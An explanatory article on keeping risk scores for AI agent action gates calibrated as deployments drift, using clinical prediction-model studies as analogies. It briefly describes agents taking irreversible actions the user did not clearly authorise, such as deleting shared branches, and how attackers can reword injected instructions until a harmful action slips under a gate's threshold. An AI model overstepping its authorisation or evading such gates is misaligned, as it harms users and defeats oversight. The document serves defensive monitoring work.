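# Keeping action-risk scores calibrated as AI agent deployments drift

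## What a risk gate does and what it means for its score to be calibrated

An action-risk score estimates the probability that an AI agent's proposed action will cause a harmful event, such as the loss of a database or a payment to the wrong account. A risk gate is software that uses this score to decide, before the action runs, whether to allow it, block it or send it to a person. Developers fit the score to records of past actions, but the agents, tools, users and tasks keep changing after launch. A score that was accurate in the first month can therefore become inaccurate without causing an error in any log. Hospitals have seen the same failure for decades in models that predict illness and death, and much of the vocabulary for describing it comes from medical statistics.

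### From proposal to decision

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or calling an outside service. Each time the agent uses a tool, the model writes a tool call with the tool's name and arguments, and the surrounding software carries it out. The risk gate sits between the model writing the call and the software carrying it out.

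Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, and the deletion could not be undone.

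A gate built on a score would start by turning this command into a record. In *AgentTrust* (2026), a design for such gates, the record holds the type of action, the tool's name, a description, the parameters, the raw command text, a session identifier and the time. The gate would then apply fixed rules, because some actions are forbidden whatever their score. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a ban on sending personal data to an outside domain without explicit approval, and uses the score only to decide whether a permitted action needs further approval or logging.

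If no fixed rule covers the branches, the scorer considers the action (a delete), the resource (a server that colleagues share), the context (whether untrusted text has influenced the agent), the chain of delegation behind the request, and any unusual sequence or volume of calls. Suppose the score is 4% and the operator's review threshold is 1%. The gate holds the command and prompts the user to confirm it. The user replies that they meant the local copies, so the agent doesn't delete the branches on the server.

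*NEXUS* (2026) has a scorer of this sort, a logistic regression on nine features of an agent's plan, with two cut-offs on a probability scale. The gates that Anthropic and OpenAI run for their coding agents instead use a language model that returns a verdict. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot from OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 actions went to the automated reviewer, which denied seven. A verdict without a probability can't be calibrated in the strict sense, though its error rates can still drift.

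### Ranking well and being right

Discrimination and calibration are two separate measures of how good a score is. Discrimination is how well the score ranks harmful actions above harmless ones. It is usually measured by the c-statistic, also called AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful action has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gets 1. Calibration is how closely predicted risk matches observed frequency. If a score is well calibrated, about 1% of the actions scored 1% turn out to be harmful.

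Suppose an operator labels 40,000 actions, 10,000 of each of four kinds, and tries two scores on them (the figures are invented).

| Kind of action | Harmful, of 10,000 | Observed frequency | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Edit a local file | 40 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Send data to an outside service | 160 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Delete data on a shared server | 640 | 6.4% | 6.4% | 3.2% |

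Both scores rank the four kinds of action correctly, and both have a c-statistic of 0.80, which is below 1 because harmful and harmless actions of the same kind share a score. But score B is half of what it should be in every row. A gate that reviews every action scored above 1% would hold the outside sends if it used score A, but with score B it would let them through, including 160 harmful ones.

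The c-statistic, or AUC, cannot reveal miscalibration because it depends only on rank. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a cancer model whose AUC would stay the same if every probability were divided by 100, though even a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery. Less extreme cases occur in practice. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites two heart-risk models with c-statistics of 0.771 and 0.776. The second overestimated risk and selected 206 of every 1,000 men for treatment, compared with 110 for the first.

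### Measures of calibration

The simplest check is the O:E ratio, the number of harmful events observed divided by the number expected. The expected number is the sum of all the scores. In the table, 850 events occurred. Score A's expected number is 850 and score B's is 425, so their ratios are 1 and 2. A score underestimates risk on average if its ratio is above 1 and overestimates it if the ratio is below 1.

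An O:E ratio of 1 can hide errors that cancel, with high scores too high and low scores too low. The calibration slope picks these up. It comes from a regression of outcomes on scores,

logit(probability of harm) = a + b × logit(score), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

and the slope is b. Its ideal value is 1. Below 1 the scores are too extreme, above 1 too timid. Take a score that is right at 1% but has a slope of 0.5: actions scored 10% then carry a risk of only about 3.2%, while actions scored 0.1% carry about 0.3%, three times what the gate assumes. Fixing b at 1 and estimating a alone gives the calibration intercept, which has an ideal value of 0 and carries much the same information as the O:E ratio. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* recommends reporting these figures with confidence intervals, for the data as a whole and ideally for key subgroups too. For an agent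 the obvious subgroups are side-effect classes, which group tools by what they can change: read only, local write, external send, irreversible delete.

A calibration curve shows calibration in the most detail. It plots observed frequency against score, either in groups or as a smoothed line, and a well-calibrated score stays close to the diagonal. The curve can bend away from the diagonal even when the intercept and slope look fine. It also needs a lot of data. In their 2019 paper, Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without. If three actions in a thousand are harmful, an operator needs about 67,000 labelled actions to find 200 harmful ones. Van Calster and colleagues consider it defensible to assess only the intercept and slope when samples are small.

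The Brier score is the average squared difference between the risk score and the outcome, counting harm as 1 and no harm as 0. A lower Brier score is better, and it reflects both discrimination and calibration. Its scale depends heavily on how common harm is. A constant risk score equal to the true rate has a Brier score of 0.25 when half of all actions are harmful and 0.0099 when 1% are. When harm is rare, even a serious error barely changes the Brier score. If every action carries a 0.6% risk, a constant risk score of 0.6% has an expected Brier score of 0.005964, while a constant risk score of 0.3%, half the true risk, has an expected Brier score of 0.005973.

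Expected calibration error (ECE), common in machine learning, has the same problem and others. It sorts actions into bins by score and averages the absolute gap between each bin's mean score and its observed frequency, weighting each bin by its size. *TCE* (Matsubara, Tax and colleagues, 2023) compares a bin where the score averages 0.49 and the frequency is 0.50 with another where the score averages 0.0001 and the frequency is 0.01. The gaps are 0.01 and 0.0099, so if the bins are the same size, the hundredfold underestimate adds slightly less to ECE than the 2% one.

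Binning makes the problem with ECE worse. With ten equal bins, the lowest covers scores from 0 to 10%, where nearly all of an ordinary agent's actions fall, so ECE reduces to the difference between the average score and the overall rate of harm. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) adds that a constant score equal to the overall rate gets a perfect ECE, and that ECE falls as the sample grows even when calibration stays the same. When harmful actions are rare, the O:E ratio is much easier to read because it expresses the error as a multiple.

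### Where the threshold comes from

Calibration matters to a gate because the threshold is a statement about money, or whatever else the operator counts as cost. Let review of an action cost C, let the harmful event cost H, and assume that review always stops the harm. If the action carries risk p, letting it through costs pH on average and reviewing it costs C. Review is therefore the cheaper choice when pH > C, which is to say when

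p > C/H.

Weather forecasters have used this rule for decades. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies it to Aesop's shepherd. A false alarm costs six villagers an hour's work, worth $60 in total, and a wolf would take sheep worth $600, so the boy should shout whenever the probability of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to nine in ten alarms may then be false. The rule therefore allows most reviews to find nothing. But it requires p to be a real probability, because if a score only ranks actions well, we can't tell which of its values corresponds to C/H.

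The assumption that review always stops the harm is optimistic. In an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among their permission prompts, and only 13.6% refused it. If reviewers catch a fraction r of harmful actions and each review costs C whether or not it catches anything, the threshold rises to C/(rH). With C at $2 and H at $200, the threshold is 1% for a perfect reviewer and about 7% for reviewers like those testers.

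Reviewers also tire. In the same experiment, the share of dangerous commands that testers blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so lowering the threshold can weaken review by producing more prompts. Roulston and Smith model a related effect, in which false alarms make people ignore warnings. Under their simplest assumptions, the best threshold for a cheap precaution rises to about 58%. However, adjusting the threshold this way saves less than 5% in their model when confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms.

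An operator may also want to review more actions than C/H implies, because C/H minimises the average loss and the operator may care more about avoiding one ruinous month. For a hazard with a base rate of one in 30, Stephenson (2025) finds in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* that the warnings that best limit extreme losses have a false alarm rate of 0.23, against 0.08 for those that minimise the average loss. H also differs between actions. If one deletion would cost $20,000 and review still costs $2, the threshold for that deletion is 0.01%.

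### An invented deployment

An invented company runs agents that edit code, update records and send messages. Reviewing an action costs $2 and a harmful event costs $200 on average, so the gate sends every action scored above 1% to a person. In a typical week, 20,000 actions score lower and pass unreviewed. Their mean predicted risk is 0.3%, which implies 60 harmful events a week, costing $12,000. The company draws a random audit sample of 2,000 of these actions, which auditors label afterwards. If the score is calibrated, they should find about 6 harmful actions.

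Then the odds of harm double for every action, but the scores don't change. (Odds are p/(1 − p), which is nearly p for small risks.) An action scored 0.6% now carries a risk of about 1.2%, so letting it through costs about $2.40 on average, up from $1.20. Review would cost only $2, but the action still passes because its score is below the 1% threshold. The same is true of nearly every action scored between 0.5% and 1%. Harm from unreviewed actions rises to about 120 events a week, at a cost of about $24,000.

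The ranking of the actions stays the same, the c-statistic hardly changes, and the calibration slope stays at 1. The O:E ratio rises to about 2. The only visible sign is that the auditors can expect about 12 harmful actions a week instead of 6, and chance variation can make that difference hard to see in any single week.

### Four kinds of drift

Drift is any change after launch that can pull scores away from observed frequencies. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) trace drift in clinical models to differences and changes in populations and measurement, and note that calibration typically suffers more than discrimination. For agent deployments, it helps to separate four kinds of drift because they need different repairs.

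The mix of actions can change. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that between October 2025 and April 2026 the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, such as deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. Such a shift can make scores miscalibrated overall if they were right only on average. Suppose edits are scored at 0.2% but their true risk is 0.15%, and deployments are scored at 0.6% but their true risk is 0.8%. With four edits to every deployment, the errors cancel and the O:E ratio is 1. With equal numbers of each, the ratio rises to 1.19, although no single action has become riskier.

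A change in the base rate makes harm more or less common in every kind of task. For example, a company might switch its agents to a new model that misreads instructions twice as often, whatever the task. The doubled odds in the invented deployment are another example. This kind of change is the simplest to correct because every score's odds are off by the same factor.

Sometimes the relationship between features and harm changes, so an action that looks the same to the scorer carries a different risk. Pushing code to a team's private repository is routine work for an agent, but if someone makes that repository public, the same command leaks the code. For this reason, Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code now checks whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted. A scorer without that feature will keep rating the push as harmless, which worsens its ranking of actions as well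 as its calibration.

Measurement drift is a change in how the system records features or outcomes. For example, an update might wrap all shell commands in one generic tool, so that the scorer receives "unknown" instead of "delete". Van Calster and colleagues warn that a model may also perform worse if its predictors are measured under a stricter protocol than in the development data. Similarly, if auditors begin to count deletions that someone restored from backup within the hour, the O:E ratio can double in a week when the agents' behavior hasn't changed.

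## What happened to clinical risk models after deployment

Hospitals routinely record admissions and deaths, so researchers can compare a risk model's predictions with outcomes years later. Studies of heart surgery, kidney injury and general hospital care have found similar patterns. The models kept ranking patients about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities moved away from the observed frequencies. The effect on decisions varied considerably.

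### Heart surgery

EuroSCORE estimates the probability that a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 317,292 operations in the British and Irish heart surgery database between 2001 and 2011. At the start, EuroSCORE predicted an average mortality of 5.6%, but 4.1% of patients died, a ratio of observed to expected deaths of 0.73. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, but 2.8% died, a ratio of 0.37, or about 2.7 predicted deaths for each one that occurred. The c-statistic, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, so anyone who monitored only that figure would have seen no reason to replace the model.

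Predictions rose because the patients changed. Their average age rose from 64.6 to 67.2, and more of them had recently had a heart attack. If the O:E ratio had stayed at 0.73, a mean prediction of 7.6% would have meant a mortality of about 5.6%. Only half that many patients died, so the risk of death for a patient with a given score had fallen by about half. In *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, Hickey, Grant and colleagues fitted regressions to more than 300,000 operations and found a change in the base rate, with the intercept, which sets the risk of a patient with no risk factors, falling steadily.

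Better anesthesia and aftercare may also have made surgeons more willing to operate on frail patients. If so, the same improvements raised predicted mortality and lowered actual mortality. Something similar could happen at a company that gives its agents riskier work because they have become more reliable.

The drift was the main reason for a new model, EuroSCORE II, released in 2012 and based on 22,381 patients from 43 countries. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 2023) examined 103,404 Dutch operations from 2013 to 2019 and found that the new model overestimated mortality in every quarter, with observed-to-expected (O:E) ratios between 0.50 and 0.95 and c-statistics between 0.82 and 0.89. Planned operations fell from 75% to 54% of the total over those years, yet the model's performance did not change substantially. Because the overestimation was present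 from the beginning, an alarm that compared each quarter only with the one before would have missed it.

Some of the variation in those ratios is due to chance. An average quarter had 3,693 operations and 103 deaths, and with so few deaths the ratio can vary by about 20% in either direction even when nothing has changed. The average also hides differences between groups of patients. Van Dijk and colleagues cite a study of patients in their eighties in which EuroSCORE II steadily underestimated mortality. An agent operator could likewise find that a risk score is too high for file edits and too low for payments.

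### Why some algorithms drifted less

Calibration also drifted in models built with more flexible algorithms than EuroSCORE's regression. Van Calster and colleagues report that Davis and colleagues used several algorithms, including logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, to model hospital-acquired kidney injury in patients admitted to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003, then checked the models on admissions up to 2012. The c-statistics stayed at roughly 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk while the incidence of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. That fall alone would have left a model that kept predicting 7.7% on average with an O:E ratio of 0.81.

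*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis on the same hospital system, compares seven methods of predicting kidney injury and of predicting death within 30 days of admission. Random forests and neural networks drifted less than the regressions. For mortality, a logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which holds the coefficients closer to zero, also drifted less than the other regressions. The thesis finds that these methods were less sensitive to changes in the mix of patients.

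A hypothetical example with AI agents suggests why. Suppose an operator fits a logistic regression to equal numbers of four kinds of action. The regression has one term for deletions and one for shared servers, but only deletions on shared servers are especially dangerous.

| Action | True risk | Regression's score |
|---|---|---|
| Edit on the user's own machine | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Edit on a shared server | 0.2% | 0.3% |
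| Delete on the user's own machine | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Delete on a shared server | 1.0% | 0.9% |

The regression has to multiply the odds by the same factor, here about 3, wherever a deletion happens. Its best fit is therefore wrong in every row, but the errors cancel, and the O:E ratio is 1 for all actions together and for deletions alone. When the work changes, edits on users' own machines grow to 70% of actions and the other three kinds shrink to 10% each. The true average risk is now 0.28% and the average score is 0.22%, so the ratio rises to 1.27. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, can give each combination its own risk. With enough data, it would have been right in every row, and its ratio would have stayed at 1.

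The L2 penalty probably helps for another reason. Smaller coefficients mean that predictions move less when the features do.

Neither property protects a model when the base rate changes. In the thesis, all the models overpredicted more as events became rarer. The kidney-injury models also diverged from one another when the relationship between predictors and outcome changed. The thesis concludes that all models need checking, and that regressions need it more often than machine-learning models. The NEXUS scorer is a logistic regression, the type of model that drifted most. Davis and colleagues later built a drift detector and compared ways of updating a model.

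### The veterans' risk score

The largest recent study comes from the same hospital system, whose Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score estimates the probability that a patient will be hospitalized or die within 90 days. Staff use the score to plan care for more than 5 million veterans. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) evaluated the version deployed in January 2019, a logistic regression trained on 2016 data. They applied its original coefficients to 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans, using one score per person each December and outcomes up to the following March.

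Kolla and colleagues focused on patients in the top tenth of scores, a cut-off that several of the system's offices use. The table gives the positive predictive value, the share of those patients who went into hospital or died. The O:E ratios, and the predictive values for 2017 and 2018, are calculated from the team's published rates.

| Scores from December | Mean predicted risk | Observed | O:E ratio | Positive predictive value |
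|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.7% | 3.76% | 1.02 | 18.3% |
| 2017 | 3.8% | 3.88% | 1.02 | 18.7% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 3.89% | 1.00 | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 3.9% | 3.13% | 0.80 | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 3.7% | 2.97% | 0.80 | 14.3% |

From 2016 to 2018, no measure drifted significantly. Over the whole period, the positive predictive value fell by 4 percentage points, and the share of event-free patients whom the score put in the top tenth rose from 8.5% to 8.8%. That rise corresponds to about 18,288 more false positives in the final year.

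Kolla and colleagues link the decline to the COVID-19 pandemic, which kept people out of hospitals and moved many appointments to the telephone. The timing only partly fits, because most of the fall in predictive value came between the 2018 and 2019 scores, and the outcome period for the 2019 scores ended in March 2020, when the pandemic had barely reached American hospitals. Something else had probably begun to lower the rate of admissions or deaths, or how often they were recorded.

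The team had found marked shifts in 19 inputs, including outpatient visits, telehealth use, hospital stays and laboratory results such as albumin. To try to reduce the drift, they also retrained the model on the 2016 data, first without any of the inputs they associated with drift and then leaving out one type at a time. Neither approach reduced the drift in any performance measure.

Simple arithmetic suggests a reason. When a cut-off always selects the top tenth,

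positive predictive value = (share of events in the top tenth × event rate) / 0.10.

The top tenth contained about 48% of the events in both 2016 and 2020. The event rate fell by 21% and the predictive value by 22%, so nearly all of the loss in predictive value came from the lower base rate, and removing inputs could not reverse it. The CAN result is a reason for operators to check the rate of harm before dropping a feature, such as session length, that has shifted.

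Recalibration would not have changed who was in the top tenth either, because it preserves the order of the scores. But if a gate uses a probability threshold, such as 1%, an O:E ratio of 0.80 means that it sends too many actions to review, and recalibration changes which actions it sends.

The AUC remained stable, but the model was miscalibrated in the highest tenths of predicted risk, where staff act on the score. The miscalibration also affected a statistic that managers relied on, the share of high-risk veterans who had a palliative care visit. This share barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020, but the proportion of false positives among the high-risk veterans who had a visit rose from 61% to 69%. The share of an agent's "high-risk" actions that people reviewed could be misleading in the same way.

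*Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*, a newer study, reports similar results for a model of severe tooth loss that its developers fitted to a US health survey in 2016 and did not update. By 2024 its AUC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but its O:E ratio had fallen from 1.01 to 0.79, meaning that it now overestimated risk. On a different national survey, the unchanged model ranked people about as well, with an AUC of 0.868, but underestimated risk, with an O:E ratio of 1.35.

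*Validation is not enough* finds that calibration worsened earlier and further than discrimination in several deployed clinical systems. The decline was more closely associated with missing inputs, late data and changes in available features than with changes in the patients. Although these are only associations, they are useful to an agent operator, who can count missing fields the day they appear but may wait weeks to learn of a harm.

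### When drift made little difference to decisions

A loss of calibration does not always lead to worse decisions. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied about 371,000 cases from a community hospital and a specialist heart and diabetes center in Germany. They trained separate models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at each hospital on data from earlier years and tested them on later years up to 2021. The AUC did not change significantly for any model. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis at the community hospital and slightly for sepsis at the heart center, but not for kidney injury.

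They then asked whether the models had become less useful, and measured this by net benefit:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t).

Here N is the number of patients, TP the number of correct alerts, FP the number of false alerts and t the threshold probability at which the system gives an alert. The last factor sets how many false alerts cancel one correct alert, which is nine at a threshold of 10%. At the thresholds that mattered to clinicians, net benefit did not differ significantly between any two years.

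One explanation is that the errors were far above the alert threshold. At the community hospital, the calibration curves deviated from the diagonal at high probabilities, but the sepsis threshold was only 2.67%. A patient whose true risk is 30% gets an alert whether the model predicts 20% or 50%. Similarly, an error in an action's risk score changes a gate's decision only if it moves the score across the threshold. In the invented deployment, the harmful errors were in actions with scores between 0.5% and 1%.

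The finding is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears. The researchers simulated deployment on past records, and most of them worked for Dedalus, which sells hospital software. They also adjusted the data so that each condition was equally common in every year before comparing net benefit across years. This is a sensible way to isolate the model's own contribution, but it removes the change in base rate that caused most of the deterioration in EuroSCORE and CAN.

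Alerts also became more frequent. At the community hospital, about 1.7% of patients had sepsis in both 2018 and 2021, but the share who received a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% to 17.2%. Even if the alerts had caught every case, only about 14% of the patients flagged in 2018 would have had sepsis, and about 10% in 2021.

The extra alerts barely change net benefit, because at a threshold of 2.67% it takes about 36 false alerts to cancel one correct alert. The 5.3 extra alerts per 100 patients therefore count as much as missing 0.15 of the 1.7 cases that occur. Nurses who have to answer the alerts might weigh them more heavily. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues note that a hospital elsewhere shut down its sepsis model when alerts more than doubled early in the pandemic.

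They think the extra alerts at the community hospital probably came from fuller patient records, since the number of observations per stay had grown. As agent sessions get longer, a scorer that reads the session history might drift in the same way.

The kidney-injury models stayed steady. To test whether small numbers explained the shifts in the sepsis and delirium models, the team reduced the size of the kidney-injury data set and, separately, made the condition rarer. Neither change produced a shift. The team hypothesizes that the labels explain the difference. They identified kidney injury by a fixed rule based on laboratory values, but identified sepsis and delirium by hospital discharge codes, which change with coding policy. If they are right, some of the apparent drift in the models came from changes in how the outcome was defined.

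### How far the analogy goes

As of December 2026, no developer or operator appears to have published a comparable record for an agent gate, comparing one score's predictions with labelled outcomes over months or years. OpenAI's snapshot of its automated reviewer contains no probabilities to compare with outcomes. The argument that agent scores would drift as clinical scores did therefore rested on the two having similar mechanisms.

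The c-statistic does not detect a uniform change in the odds, whether the cause is better surgery or a worse language model. The clinical studies show that such changes are common and can grow large before anyone corrects them.

The pace of drift varied between these models. EuroSCORE's observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio halved over ten years, a loss of about 7% a year. CAN stayed within 2% of a perfect ratio for three years, then lost a fifth in one year. A yearly check would have been adequate for EuroSCORE but too slow for CAN. No one has the data to say which pattern is more typical for agents.

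Sudden changes are probably more common in agent deployments than in surgery. Surgical practice improves gradually across many hospitals, but a company can move all its agents to a new model in an afternoon, and every action after that comes from the new model. A new tool or a rewritten system prompt (the standing instructions an agent receives) can change agents' actions just as abruptly. In one respect the operator's task is easier than the hospital's, because the operator knows the date of the change in advance and auditors can label more actions just after it.

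The direction of the error may also differ. EuroSCORE, the kidney-injury models and CAN all came to overestimate risk as bad outcomes grew rarer. In a gate, overestimating risk wastes reviewers' time and may tire them, but it does not let more harmful actions through. The same could happen if agents become more reliable, but if they get harder tasks or wider permissions, the score would underestimate risk, as in the invented deployment. The clinical cases include fewer examples of that more dangerous error, so their mostly tolerable outcomes should not reassure us much about agents.

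The analogy with clinical models fails most clearly when agents face attackers. Patients do not alter their blood tests to get a lower risk score, but someone who hides instructions for an agent in a web page can keep rewording them until the harmful action gets a low score. Harmful actions then accumulate among those the gate lets through, and the scores become worse at ranking harmful actions above safe ones. Discrimination stayed stable in clinical settings where no one was trying to defeat the model, so an operator whose agents read untrusted text cannot count on the same stability.

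Agents' harmful events also vary more than the outcome EuroSCORE predicts, which is a single event that every hospital records in the same way. An agent's harmful event may be a lost file that someone restores in a minute or a leak of customer data. A single O:E ratio covering both would mostly reflect lost files, so it might barely change if leaks became ten times as common.

Outcome labels are usually poorer for agents than for patients. A leak can stay undiscovered for months, and two auditors may disagree about whether a deletion did any harm. Acting on a score can also change the outcome. Van Calster and colleagues point out that a score can lead doctors to treat a patient and so prevent the death it predicted. The problem is worse when a gate blocks an agent's action, because the action then has no outcome to label.

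Agents produce far more cases than hospitals, but the advantage shrinks once people have to label them. If the score is calibrated, the invented company's audit sample of 2,000 actions a week should contain about 78 harmful actions a quarter. The Dutch heart registry averaged 103 deaths a quarter. Even if its auditors recognised every harmful action they saw, the company would therefore measure its O:E ratio slightly less precisely than the ratio for Dutch heart surgery can be measured.

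## Defining the harmful event and calibrating the score at launch

A harmful event is harder to define than a death, the outcome EuroSCORE predicts. An operator of AI agents must therefore define in writing what counts as harmful before anyone can label an action, fit a probability to the labels or tell later that the probability has drifted.

### Writing the event definition

In one incident logged by Anthropic, a user told an agent "cancel my job". The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. If the guess was right, one auditor might label the action harmless because nobody lost anything, while another might label it harmful because the user never named that job. Damage and unauthorized actions have different base rates, so a score calibrated for one definition of harm will be miscalibrated for the other.

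In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) define harm by authorization, using an almost mechanical rule. For each of 128 test prompts, they listed the targets that the agent could change and those it had to preserve. A request to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" in the development queue covers only jobs with that ticket number, owner and queue. An action is unsafe if it affects anything else. A language model applied this rule to every action, and a person independently labelled 50 of them. The model and the person agreed on 44, a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.82. One more sentence in the definition would have settled three of the six disagreements, which were about whether a permitted change was still safe if the agent made it by editing a file instead of running the usual command.

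The definition also needs a minimum severity. In a review of flagged sessions, Anthropic rated severity from 0 to 10. A 0 is a reversible change to the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, a 7 is damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database, and a 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company. A second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

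The minimum severity that counts as harmful can greatly change a gate's measured accuracy. On synthetic prompt-injection cases (hostile instructions planted in text that the agent reads), OpenAI's reviewer missed 0.7% when Trębacz and colleagues counted only remote code execution, theft of secrets and uploads to outside services, and 9.8% when they also counted destructive deletions and data tampering. They report that the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it rated them as not serious enough, and that their own researchers often agreed.

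For the invented company, a workable definition might be: "An action is harmful if, within 30 days, we find that it changed, deleted or disclosed data without the user's authorization, and undoing the effect took more than 15 minutes of someone's time or was impossible." This settles in advance how to label a deletion that someone restored from backup.

The 30 days are the observation window. Suppose that 60% of harmful events are discovered within a day and 90% within 30 days. A score fitted to one-day labels predicts only the events discovered within a day. If auditors later switch to 30-day labels, the O:E ratio rises from 1 to 1.5 even though the agents' behavior hasn't changed. A long window includes more of the harmful events but delays every calibration check, because an action from last week can't yet be labeled harmless.

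Even a clear definition can depend on facts that the scorer never receives. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which removes old build files and compiles a program again. A file in the project determines what `make clean` deletes. In one workspace it removes only files that the build can recreate, and in another it removes the source code and its history. If the command is destructive in one workspace in 100, a scorer that reads only the command can be perfectly calibrated by giving it 1% everywhere, but it can't identify the dangerous workspace.

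Wu and colleagues built a gate that runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace, then judges the observed effects. Harm occurred in 6.7% of 682 tasks with this gate, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems. The gate only works for effects it can roll back, so it keeps the copy off the network. The scorer still has to judge an email or a payment from the request.

### Call, plan or run

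A score can apply to a single tool call, to a plan of several calls or to a whole run, and the probability of harm can differ between them. If each of 50 calls has a 0.1% chance of causing harm and the chances are independent, the run has a 4.9% chance. If harm could come only from one misunderstanding that would make all 50 calls harmful, the run's chance is still 0.1%. An operator therefore can't get a calibrated score for runs just by combining calibrated scores for calls.

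The choice of unit also affects accuracy figures. On one benchmark, OpenAI's reviewer has a recall (the share of harmful cases caught) of 96.1%, but Trębacz and colleagues count a run as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it. If its errors were independent, a reviewer with a 50% chance of rejecting each harmful action would catch 97% of runs that contained five of them. The agent might already have taken several of those actions before the reviewer rejected one.

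Scoring calls in isolation has the opposite weakness. Reading a customer file and sending a report to an outside service are each normal, but sending the report may be a leak if the agent has just read the file. *NEXUS* tested this on 120 invented sessions, 95 of which became unsafe at a known turn. When the monitor judged each turn separately, it caught none of the 95. When it also kept a record of exposed data, permissions used, repeated unsafe attempts and total cost, it caught all 95 and stopped none of the 25 legitimate sessions. Because the developers wrote the sessions themselves, this perfect result mostly confirms that the record holds the right information.

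*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the whole workflow one risk budget. Each step uses some of the budget, so a risky early step leaves less for later ones. The gate samples possible outcomes of the next step and checks whether their average risk, weighted toward the worst outcomes, fits within the remaining budget. The risk values come from rules and a language model's ratings. They are not probabilities of a defined event, so an operator would still have to calibrate them against outcomes.

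For most gates, the practical unit is the call, because it is the last point where the gate can stop anything. The scorer can still use the history of the run as a feature. If it does, auditors need the same history when they label the call. The record also needs a run identifier so analysts can group calls that share a cause.

### Splitting the data by time

Calibration needs labelled actions that the raw scorer has not been trained on, because a model usually performs better on its training data than on new data. The operator should train the scorer on the oldest of three consecutive periods, fit the map from raw score to probability on the next, and test the result on the latest. The test period has to end at least one observation window before the analysis, or recent harm will be missing from the labels.

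Splitting the data at random into fitting and test sets can hide drift that is already under way. If the rate of harm rises steadily from 0.2% to 0.4% over ten months, both sets will have a rate of about 0.3%, and the O:E ratio will be about 1. If the operator instead fits the score on the first eight months, when the rate averages 0.28%, and tests it on the last two, when it averages 0.38%, the ratio will be about 1.36. The second ratio is a better guide to calibration in the first month after launch.

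Random splits also put calls from the same run on both sides, which makes the test too easy. Assigning each run to the period in which it began avoids this. Confidence intervals should also account for this grouping, because ten harmful calls from one run provide much less information than ten from separate runs. Ji and colleagues did so by resampling whole prompts instead of single actions.

### From raw score to probability

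Platt scaling passes the raw score s through an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × s))).

The operator chooses a and b to minimize the log loss over the calibration cases,

−Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)],

where y is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one. If s is the logit of a raw probability, this is the same regression that gives the calibration slope. Changing a multiplies every action's odds by the same factor, and changing b spreads the scores out or draws them together. As long as b is positive, the ranking of the actions stays the same.

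When harm is rare, developers often weight the harmful cases so that both classes count equally in training, which makes the map necessary. The model then scores actions as if half of them were harmful. If the true rate is 0.3%, an action of average risk gets a raw score of about 50%. Platt scaling with b = 1 and a = ln(0.003/0.997), or about −5.8, can bring that score back to 0.3%.

Isotonic regression assumes only that risk never falls as the raw score rises. It sorts the n calibration cases by raw score and finds the fitted probabilities that minimize

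Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)², subject to p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ pₙ.

The usual algorithm goes through the cases in order of score and averages neighbors whenever a higher score has a lower observed frequency of harm. For example, six cases might have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means harmful. The second case is harmful and the third is not, so the algorithm merges them at 1/2. The fourth is also harmless, so it joins them and the average falls to 1/3. The fitted probabilities are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1, which rise in steps.

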